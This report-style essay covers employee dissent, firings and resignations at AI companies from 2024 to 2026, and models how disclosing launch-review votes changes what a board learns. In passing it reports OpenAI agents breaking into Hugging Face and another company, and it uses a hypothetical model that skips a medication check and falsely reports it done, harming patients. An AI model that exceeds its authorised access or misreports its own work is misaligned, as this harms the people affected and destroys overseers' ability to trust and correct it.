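In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo broke the story in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing an anonymous source. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* linked the firings to the struggle of the previous November because Aschenbrenner was close to Sutskever.

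Two months later Aschenbrenner said on a podcast that he had written a memo arguing that the company's security could not stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with some directors after a security incident. He said managers reprimanded him for going to the board. He also said the leak consisted of a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, had not led to his dismissal.

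Outsiders cannot settle whether OpenAI retaliated against Aschenbrenner for using the correct internal route, as he claims, or enforced a rule that any company with valuable secrets needs. Izmailov never gave a public account, so nobody outside knows whether he had objected to anything. The subject of the memo came up again in the emails that two other employees sent to top executives before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

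In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. In hindsight, readers of Saunders's "no comment" could not have known whether he had nothing to say or was not allowed to speak.

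Altman said he had not known about the threat to cancel former employees' shares and was embarrassed by it. Within a week, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork, released most former employees from it and promised not to cancel anyone's shares. None of the other disputes changed a company's conduct as quickly. The journalists had documents, so OpenAI could not dispute the facts, and dropping the clause didn't delay any products.

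On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. Six of the thirteen, four of them still at OpenAI, withheld their names.

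OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and considered rigorous debate crucial. The signatories had asked for a procedure for raising concerns, not for changes to any decision about a model. Lawmakers have since done more than the companies to create such a procedure.

### Advertising, adult content and the Pentagon

A researcher at OpenAI and another at Anthropic publicly resigned in the second week of February 2026. Neither resigned over a dangerous model, although Future Humanism (2026) presented them as part of a wave of safety staff quitting with dire warnings.

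Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI, objected in an essay for *The New York Times* to its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that this business model could harm users, because people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, and a company that depends on advertising would be tempted to use this information to manipulate them. She had joined hoping to help OpenAI anticipate such problems, but had come to think it had stopped asking about them. OpenAI said that advertisers would not see people's conversations or influence the chatbot's answers, and it went ahead with the plan.

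Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. He named no decision that he opposed, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic should have changed in response. He was also worried about crises well beyond AI. He was proud of his recent work on internal transparency mechanisms, so he knew the company's channels better than most. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

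The same week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a policy executive who had opposed its plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT. Among other things, she doubted that the company could keep children away from it. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation false. The company later put adult mode on hold, which suggests her worry had some merit but does not settle why she lost her job.

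At the end of February, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon spread to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Altman soon conceded that the timing had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance.

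Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics, resigned on 7 March, after those amendments. She thought that AI had a proper role in national defence, but that surveillance without a court's approval and weapons without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both. Kalinowski said her complaint was mainly about governance, because the company had announced the deal before defining the limits. The Chilcot inquiry criticised Blair's cabinet for much the same thing. In this report's terms, Kalinowski's objection is about ethics rather than safety, though the difference is small for weapons.

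### A letter that the executives signed

The largest employee letter so far was also the least rebellious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists the events that preceded it. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company.

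A week later staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such development deliberately.

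Some news reports made the statement sound stronger than it was. ABC13 Houston (2026) ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Fortune (2026) was closer to the text when it described a request for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,300 by September.

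The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had resigned after Altman's dismissal in 2023 and returned when Altman did. They were asking a government to solve a problem their companies shared, not objecting to a decision by their own company, so an ordinary employee risked little by signing. Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A researcher who had privately thought the pace too fast could now see that a thousand colleagues took that possibility seriously, which probably mattered more than the request itself. By October, Constantin reported, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan. The summer's break-ins would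 have pushed them in that direction anyway.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation posts in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

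Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, which critics used against him, and he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which supporters cited in his favor. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The interview does not mention any internal complaint, and it is hard to see where he could have sent one, because Anthropic's procedure covers breaches of its policy and he objected to the company's whole strategy.

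Anthropic first replied with a standard statement about its strong safeguards. Five days after the posts, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, a critical blog post, paddo (2026) compares Coxon's posts with an essay Amodei had published the day before. Coxon and Amodei agree on the danger but not on the remedy. Coxon wanted governments to consider costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little harsh, since Amodei had publicly committed to a slower pace and employees can now hold him to it.

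Two team leads at Anthropic agreed with Coxon before their chief executive did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team and said he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that more senior employees were more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts by other employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, one of whom said he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

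Hubinger and Marks confirmed what Coxon said about people's beliefs, but Hubinger did not repeat the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and neither resigned. In terms of the four duties, they continued to carry out the company's decisions and keep its secrets, but declined to reassure the public on its behalf. Nobody has reported that Anthropic penalised them.

A British minister who wrote that the government had no plan for the most serious problem in her department would normally lose her post the same day. Prime ministers have made exceptions, as Blair did when he kept Clare Short after she called his approach to Iraq "reckless". Marks's disclaimer resembles Eric Heffer's claim to be speaking only as the member for Liverpool Walton, but Heffer was dismissed anyway. A company needs such discipline less than a cabinet does, because it does not depend on winning a vote in the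 Commons.

It is less clear what Anthropic was tolerating. Hubinger's view of the danger was close to the one Amodei had already published, so it contradicted no company position. Dismissing the head of alignment science while tens of millions of people were reading his post would also have been very damaging, and prime ministers tend to be most tolerant of the colleagues they need to keep. Public criticism of a particular launch by someone less senior would be a better test, but no such case has come to light at Anthropic. Nobody announced terms beforehand, as Wilson and Cameron did, so a junior researcher who read the exchange could not know whether she had the same freedom.

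### Three dismissals and a resignation in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as relayed in Sinkewicz's (2026) *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The company told reporters that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work. It told CBS News that its inquiry had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

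OpenAI did not disclose what the information was or who received it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the *Journal* later identified the researchers, citing anonymous sources, as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The researchers wrote to the company's oversight bodies a week after the dismissals.

Only OpenAI and the three researchers have the facts needed to judge whether this was a safety dispute. The researchers may have passed on evidence of a danger that managers had refused to act on, or they may equally have been careless with material that could help an attacker, at a company whose models had just broken into other people's systems. California's whistleblower law does not name private safety organisations as recipients, so a researcher who discloses information to one probably does so at her own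 risk. But OpenAI increasingly relies on outside evaluators, and its staff need to know which disclosures are approved cooperation and which are leaks.

David Robinson's resignation became public two days after the *Journal*'s story. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with the dismissals. In his essay, Robinson described OpenAI's method as trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and argued that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan like nuclear plants or busy airports, and wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

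"Perhaps I should have stayed and fought" for changes to staffing and culture, Robinson wrote, but he and his colleagues were too busy sprinting to consider big changes, let alone make them. He did not describe retaliation or a manager who refused to listen. Epstein and colleagues found that overworked judges write fewer dissents, and Robinson's account suggests that overwork also reduces dissent among safety staff. He concluded that the incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company.

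OpenAI's spokesman listed measures that were mostly under way already, and said the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, as it had that same week when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson could fairly reply that the decision is easy when a model fails its tests. He was complaining that people had so little time to ask whether the tests and the habits around them were good enough.

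### How the disputes came to light

The table below lists seventeen disputes, counting departures over the same matter as one. Classifying them required judgement, and several could fit under two headings.

| Dispute | Main subject | How the public first learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Altman's removal, November 2023 | Personal conduct | Board announcement |
| OpenAI: Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, April 2024 | Security, by Aschenbrenner's account | Leak |
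| OpenAI: Leike, May 2024 | Safety | Resignation |
| OpenAI: exit agreements, May 2024 | Business (contract terms) | Leak |
| Several companies: "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Safety | Letter |
| OpenAI: Brundage and Campbell, late 2024 | Safety | Resignation |
| OpenAI: Balaji, October 2024 | Business (copyright) | Resignation |
| OpenAI: Hitzig, February 2026 | Business (advertising) | Resignation |
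| OpenAI: policy executive, February 2026 | Personal conduct, by the company's account | Leak |
| Anthropic: Sharma, February 2026 | Ethics | Resignation |
| Google and OpenAI: military uses, February 2026 | Ethics | Letter |
| OpenAI: Kalinowski, March 2026 | Ethics | Resignation |
| OpenAI: emails about security, 2026 | Security | Leak |
| Several companies: *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Safety | Letter |
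| Anthropic: Coxon, September 2026 | Safety | Resignation |
| OpenAI: three researchers, October 2026 | Unclear | Leak |
| OpenAI: Robinson, October 2026 | Safety | Resignation |

Eight of the seventeen disputes are about safety or security, three about ethics, three about business and two about personal conduct, and one is impossible to classify. Eight became public because someone left, five through a leak and three through a letter. The board had to announce the remaining one, Altman's removal, but the reasons came out only later, in interviews and sworn testimony. No company in any of the seventeen disputes published an employee's objection alongside the decision it concerned, the way a court publishes a dissent.

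The duty of confidentiality limits what people write after they leave. Leike gave no figures for computing power, Coxon named no launch, and Robinson identified no specific report as misleading. Readers learn that a well-placed person is alarmed but get little that anyone could check. Most of the disputes with checkable facts, such as the one over exit agreements, became public through leaks, and people can lose their jobs for leaking.

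The list cannot show how well the internal routes work, because an objection that a company deals with properly does not become public. For example, staff at one company might raise 200 safety objections in a year. Managers settle 195 to everyone's satisfaction, and the other five objectors resign in public. At a second company, staff might raise ten objections and managers ignore them all, so five objectors resign in public and five give up quietly. Newspapers would report five resignations at each company.

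The figures are invented because no AI company publishes the real ones. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it disclosed two disappointing evaluations. An anxious employee may have pushed for those tests, or urged the company to take the results seriously, but outsiders would never know. Errors in the other direction are just as likely. A researcher whose visa depends on her job, or who still hopes to win the next argument, may keep a serious objection to herself for years.

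For the same reason, the fact that OpenAI has twelve entries and Anthropic has two doesn't show that OpenAI treats its critics worse. OpenAI has faced more press attention since 2023, and many people with strong views on safety left it for Anthropic, where they may have had less to object to or felt more loyalty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has imperfect procedures and nervous staff, but it can at least count its formal objections and look up how each ended.

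## One model launch decided under four different rules

This launch and its numbers are invented. Five reviewers at an AI company judge whether a new model is safe to release, and the majority decides. Before the review, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer works alone and is right 70% of the time in either case. One of them, a researcher, found that the model sometimes skips a step and reports having done it. She and a colleague vote no, the other three vote yes, and the company launches.

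### What a vote of three to two is worth

A reviewer votes yes on 70% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by r = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Each no vote divides the odds by r, so a yes and a no cancel out, and only the margin m, the yes votes minus the no votes, matters. The odds that the model is safe are rᵐ to 1, and the probability is rᵐ / (1 + rᵐ). After a vote of 3 to 2, the margin is one and the probability is 70%, the same as after a single reviewer's yes. It is about 93% after 4 to 1 and about 99% after 5 to 0.

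A board that hears only "approved" has to average over these votes. Suppose there are 10,000 such decisions, half on safe models and half on unsafe ones. There are ten ways to pick the three reviewers who vote yes, so the probability of exactly three yes votes is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%, for a safe model and 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13%, for an unsafe one. The other rows are calculated the same way.

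| Vote to approve | Safe models | Unsafe models | Share of approvals | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1,544 | 661 | 44% | 70% |
| 4 to 1 | 1,801 | 142 | 39% | 93% |
| 5 to 0 | 840 | 12 | 17% | 99% |
| Any majority | 4,185 | 815 | 100% | 84% |

The board should therefore put the probability that an approved model is safe at 84%, which is too high for nearly half of the approvals it hears about and too low for the rest. Knowing the votes can change its decisions. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is four times as bad as holding back a safe one, so that a release needs odds of safety better than 4 to 1. Approval alone implies odds of about 5 to 1, so the board releases every approved model. If it knew the votes, it would hold back the models that passed by 3 to 2. That would stop 661 unsafe releases and delay 1,544 safe ones, which is worthwhile under this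 assumption. If an unsafe release were ten times as bad, a board that heard only "approved" should release nothing, but one that knew the votes could still release every model that passed by 4 to 1 or better.

The even starting odds are pessimistic, since a model that reaches a vote has usually passed earlier tests. If nine in ten such models were safe, the risk would be about 2% given only the word "approved" and 4.5% given a vote of 3 to 2. A board told only "approved" would still underestimate the risk of a close decision by about half.

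Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, studied people who put the same question to several AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. When they split 8 to 6, however, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time, because its margin is just two votes.

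They also point out that disagreement is normal in a good panel. By the same arithmetic, the five reviewers will be unanimous only about one time in six. If a company reports unanimous approval launch after launch, its reviewers may be right much more than 70% of the time, or the cases may be easy. Otherwise, the reviewers are making the same mistakes or keeping their doubts to themselves.

### When the reviewers have read the same tests

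So far the example has assumed that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Real reviewers would probably read the same test results, and if the tests missed a danger, all five could miss it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a group like this grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, rather than certainty.

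Suppose the company's tests point the right way 80% of the time, and each reviewer reads them correctly five times in six. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6), so checking the reviewers one by one wouldn't reveal that they share a source of error. A 3 to 2 vote is also still right 70% of the time. But 4 to 1 and 5 to 0 votes are each right about 80% of the time, instead of the 93% and 99% expected if the reviewers erred independently. Unanimous votes are therefore less informative, yet they are more common, making up 40% of approvals instead of 17%.

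*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in AI models, which developers often use to grade other models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. They shared so many mistakes that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 99.99%.

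Even a rare fault in the procedure can limit what unanimity proves. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) gives the example of witnesses who pick a suspect out of a line-up. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and one line-up in a hundred is biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a bug in the test software that makes every model look safe.

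The board needs the researcher's reasons as well as her vote, because the same 4 to 1 vote can imply different chances that the model is safe. Suppose four reviewers approve after reading the shared tests, while she votes no because of a test she designed and ran herself. If her test is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the model has a 63% chance of being safe. That chance would be 80% if she had read the same tests as her colleagues and merely disagreed about them, and 93% if all five had their own evidence.

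Discussion can reveal such evidence, but it can also erase the disagreement. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models groups whose members hold different evidence and disclose it only when they disagree with the majority. In one example, five pieces of evidence favour the better option and four favour the worse one. Two of the three members initially favour the better option. The third then discloses two pieces of evidence for the worse option, and the group unanimously chooses it. The two who had been right never disclosed their evidence because they had started in the majority. In a very large group, the better option usually keeps enough supporters to win the others back, but a launch committee is small. A company could guard against this by having every reviewer, including those who approve, file a vote and reasons before the meeting and vote again after it.

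### Who knows what, and when

Three months after the launch decided by a vote of 3 to 2, the company reviews whether to let the model work for longer without supervision. Two months after that, the model reports to a hospital pharmacy that it has checked a batch of prescriptions for dangerous interactions. It had skipped the check, and several patients fall seriously ill.

| Rule | Launch day | Review after three months | After the accident |
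|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet rule | The committee knows the vote; the board and staff hear "approved" | Members who are still there remember; the minutes mention a concern but no name | Investigators find the minutes; all five reviewers share the blame |
| Agreement to differ | Everyone knows who disagrees, if the chief executive has allowed it | The dissenters' statements are on file, but they have seen no newer data | The public can find the dissent on this launch, though not on others |
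| Court rule | The board and the public have the vote, the majority's reasons and the dissent | Staff can check both opinions against three months of use | Anyone can see who gave the warning and why the majority went ahead |
| Agency rule | The objector and senior managers know of the objection, and perhaps the ruling | Staff can look up the objection and the ruling | Investigators find who ruled on the objection, and on what evidence |

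Under the cabinet rule, the researcher helps with the launch, keeps the vote secret and lets the company use her name in its upbeat post. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministerial Code* (2025) requires ministers to abide by collective decisions "and defend them as necessary", which is close to what the communications office wants from her. The board believes 84%, although the committee's vote justifies 70%.

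Under the cabinet rule, the company also never finds out how good its reviewers are, because it has no votes to count. Suppose the researcher is right 90% of the time and her colleagues 70%. Her no vote then divides the odds that the model is safe by nine, and a model that passes by 3 to 2 over her objection has only a 38% chance of being safe. Named votes would let the company discover the difference in accuracy, but slowly, because a reviewer who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten decisions right.

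Outsiders may not even be able to see the minutes. In June 2026 the First-tier Tribunal upheld the Cabinet Office's decision to withhold information about ministerial communications from a requester (*The Cabinet Office v The Information Commissioner*). Freedom of information law doesn't cover private AI companies, so the public would probably have to wait for a lawsuit or a leak.

Under an agreement to differ, the chief executive announces that reviewers may publicly oppose this one launch. That freedom could be as narrow as it was for David Cameron's dissenting ministers in 2016. They could not argue for leaving the EU from the despatch box, where ministers speak for the government in the Commons (Dathan, 2016, *EU referendum*), and they lost access to civil service briefings on the referendum (Foster, 2016, *EU referendum*).

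On similar terms, the researcher could discuss the skipped steps in an interview but not with a customer on a sales call. She would also stop receiving new test results on the subject, so by the three-month review she would be arguing from old data. She would need permission first, and prime ministers have mostly given it to people who could do damage by leaving.

Under the court rule, the committee publishes its vote, the majority's reasons and her dissent together. She might write that the model falsely reported a step in 14 of 200 long tasks, and the majority might answer that most of those steps were trivial. Notes of their discussion stay private, which is probably wise because officials at the Federal Reserve stopped asking questions once they knew that transcripts would be published. At the review, staff can see whether the false reports have stayed trivial. But nobody has to look,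 and the majority can ignore the dissent, as judges often do.

Under the agency rule, unlike the court rule, the researcher gets an official answer. The researcher files an objection, and someone else has to rule on it by a deadline. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an AI project's internal audit team could make these rulings. If the company copies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for drafts, the launch waits for the answer, which under the agency's 2026 targets should take no more than 15 business days. If it copies the procedure for settled positions, the launch goes ahead while the objection is reviewed. The ruling might allow the launch but keep the model out of hospitals until a second round of tests. The three-month review could then check whether the company had met that condition.

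The agency rule, however, responds to filed objections, not votes. If the researcher files an objection and the colleague who also voted no does not, the board sees only one objector. It may assume that the vote was 4 to 1 and that the model has a 93% chance of being safe, when the vote was 3 to 2 and the true figure is 70%. A company would do better to combine the two rules, publishing the votes as a court does and answering each objection as an agency does.

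A published proposal comes close to this combination. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A company must report whether notable disagreements arose over the results, even if none did. For full credit, it must also summarise any disagreements and explain how it dealt with them.

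In their fictional sample text, three of eight members of a safety team dispute a model's risk rating, each for a different reason. Three outside experts review the dispute for three days and side with the majority, 2 to 1. The chief executive and the head of safety keep the rating but agree to test the model again sooner, and the company shares every position with the British and American government institutes that study AI safety. Readers of such a report would learn how opinion split, why, and what changed as a result, but the standard is voluntary.

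### Lawsuits and securities filings

The company's lawyers would probably be the first to object. If the patients sue, they can demand internal documents, and a signed warning that the model reports skipped checks as completed would be strong evidence that the company knew about the problem. If the company is publicly traded, investors could also compare the warning with its securities filings and claim that the company misled them. Lawyers might therefore advise reviewers to raise doubts by phone rather than in writing.

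That advice is less safe than it sounds because courts can also order companies to hand over emails and chat messages, which tend to contain the warning without the majority's reasons for going ahead. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a company that tells investors it believes its conduct is legal but doesn't mention that one junior lawyer had doubts while six senior colleagues approved. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that this omission would not make the statement misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. An undisclosed vote of 3 to 2 would be a harder case, and a company that told investors after such a vote that its reviewers all agreed would be lying.

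Having no record also carries a legal risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, over a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety.

Sealing the record so that only the board and an auditor can read it limits publicity, but a court could still demand it. American law already shields certain reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations from use in most lawsuits, while leaving patients' medical records available. Congress could protect a reviewer's written objection in the same way and leave the test results available. People injured by the model would then lose their clearest proof that somebody had warned the company.

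A company might also stop looking for problems that it would have to write down. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this danger in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper on models that companies use for their own research. They suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential, which would make companies more willing to let them look.

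### Dangerous detail

Some objections would help an attacker, because a reviewer who says that a safeguard fails may have to describe how to get around it. McCaslin and colleagues would leave such details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, which adds a statement to the report. Charnock and colleagues say it is mostly safe for companies to describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but that details of particular safeguards and monitoring systems could help an attacker evade them. For some commercially sensitive information, they propose telling regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay.

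The pharmacy model is an easier case. The company could announce at launch that two of five reviewers thought the model misreported its own work, and publish the test on a fixed date some months later. It should set the date in the original decision, because a company that promises to publish "when appropriate" can delay indefinitely. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be far too long, since the company would have replaced the model several times by then.

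### Objecting for the wrong reasons

A reviewer could use an objection to slow down a rival team or to bargain for something else. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a worse case, in which someone sabotages a project under the guise of a safety concern. To guard against this, she proposes that any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, but extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, starting within about an hour. Launches could work the same way, with one objection delaying a launch by a few days and any longer delay requiring a ruling.

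McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions about a model. Objectors could reasonably do the same. The researcher might write that she would withdraw her objection if the model made fewer than two false reports in 200 new tasks. Someone who objects for tactical reasons will find it harder to name a test, because the model might pass it.

Dissent for self-protection is harder to deal with. A reviewer who always votes no will have opposed every launch that led to an accident, and a recorded objection can spare a Chinese company director from legal liability. But his vote gives no information about whether a particular model is safe. If one of the two no votes in the example came from such a reviewer, the informative votes split 3 to 1, and the chance that the model is safe rises from 70% to 84%. Colleagues who know his habits will discount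 his vote, but a board member reading the record for the first time won't know to do so.

The company can reduce the problem by asking reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no, and by keeping every reviewer's forecast, including those of reviewers who approve. A reviewer who sees a 30% chance of a serious incident in each of ten launches should expect about three incidents. If there are none, he has probably been exaggerating. This works only for launches that go ahead, because nobody can observe the incidents that a cancelled launch would have caused.

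### Small groups and insecure jobs

Anonymity offers little protection in a committee of five. Even if the company publishes only the count, colleagues can usually work out who voted no, especially when one person ran the test that the objection describes. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting a surrogate speak for the dissenter, but colleagues could still work out whom the surrogate represented. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of a workshop with eight people at one company, had the same problem. Its first author was also the company's AI governance officer, and the survey could not be fully anonymous. The researchers instead promised to keep individual answers from the employer and report only combined results.

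A launch committee could adopt a similar rule, with a short list of people who may see the names. It could also publish vote totals once a year, for instance that 5 of 14 launches passed by a single vote. That would protect reviewers better than publishing the count for each launch, but customers could not tell whether the product they use was one of the five.

Dunoff and Pollack warned international courts against combining public votes with renewable terms, and an employee whose manager reviews her pay every year has less protection than any judge they studied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on speak-up culture because the company's policy on raising concerns guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. A company can't offer its reviewers jobs for life, but it could give them fixed terms on the committee that only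 the board can cut short, and let someone outside the product teams set their pay. An auditor could compare dissenters' pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues a year later, though with so few dissenters the comparison would catch only blatant retaliation.

Reviewers also need someone to turn to other than the people who outvoted them. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, argues in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that a concern should go anonymously and simultaneously to every board member, a regulator and a government body with technical expertise. He contrasts this with a hotline to one director, who can recognise the caller and keep the matter quiet. In his example, the company has 30 days to explain how it will address the concern. If it does not reply, the employee may talk to a reporter, disclosing as little confidential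 information as possible.

Companies would resist that last step, and a regulator might not want every disputed test result. The deadline is the most useful part because the company faces consequences if it doesn't answer. An employee who gets a bad answer on day 29 has fewer options, which is a reason to let her appeal to the board committee or the auditor.

None of this helps if staff don't use it. *Call on AI Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew on interviews with current and former staff and reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. It asks companies to publish their policies, and it found that no major AI company published data on outcomes. The most useful figures would be how many objections staff filed, how many were answered on time, and how many of the objectors were still at the company a year later.
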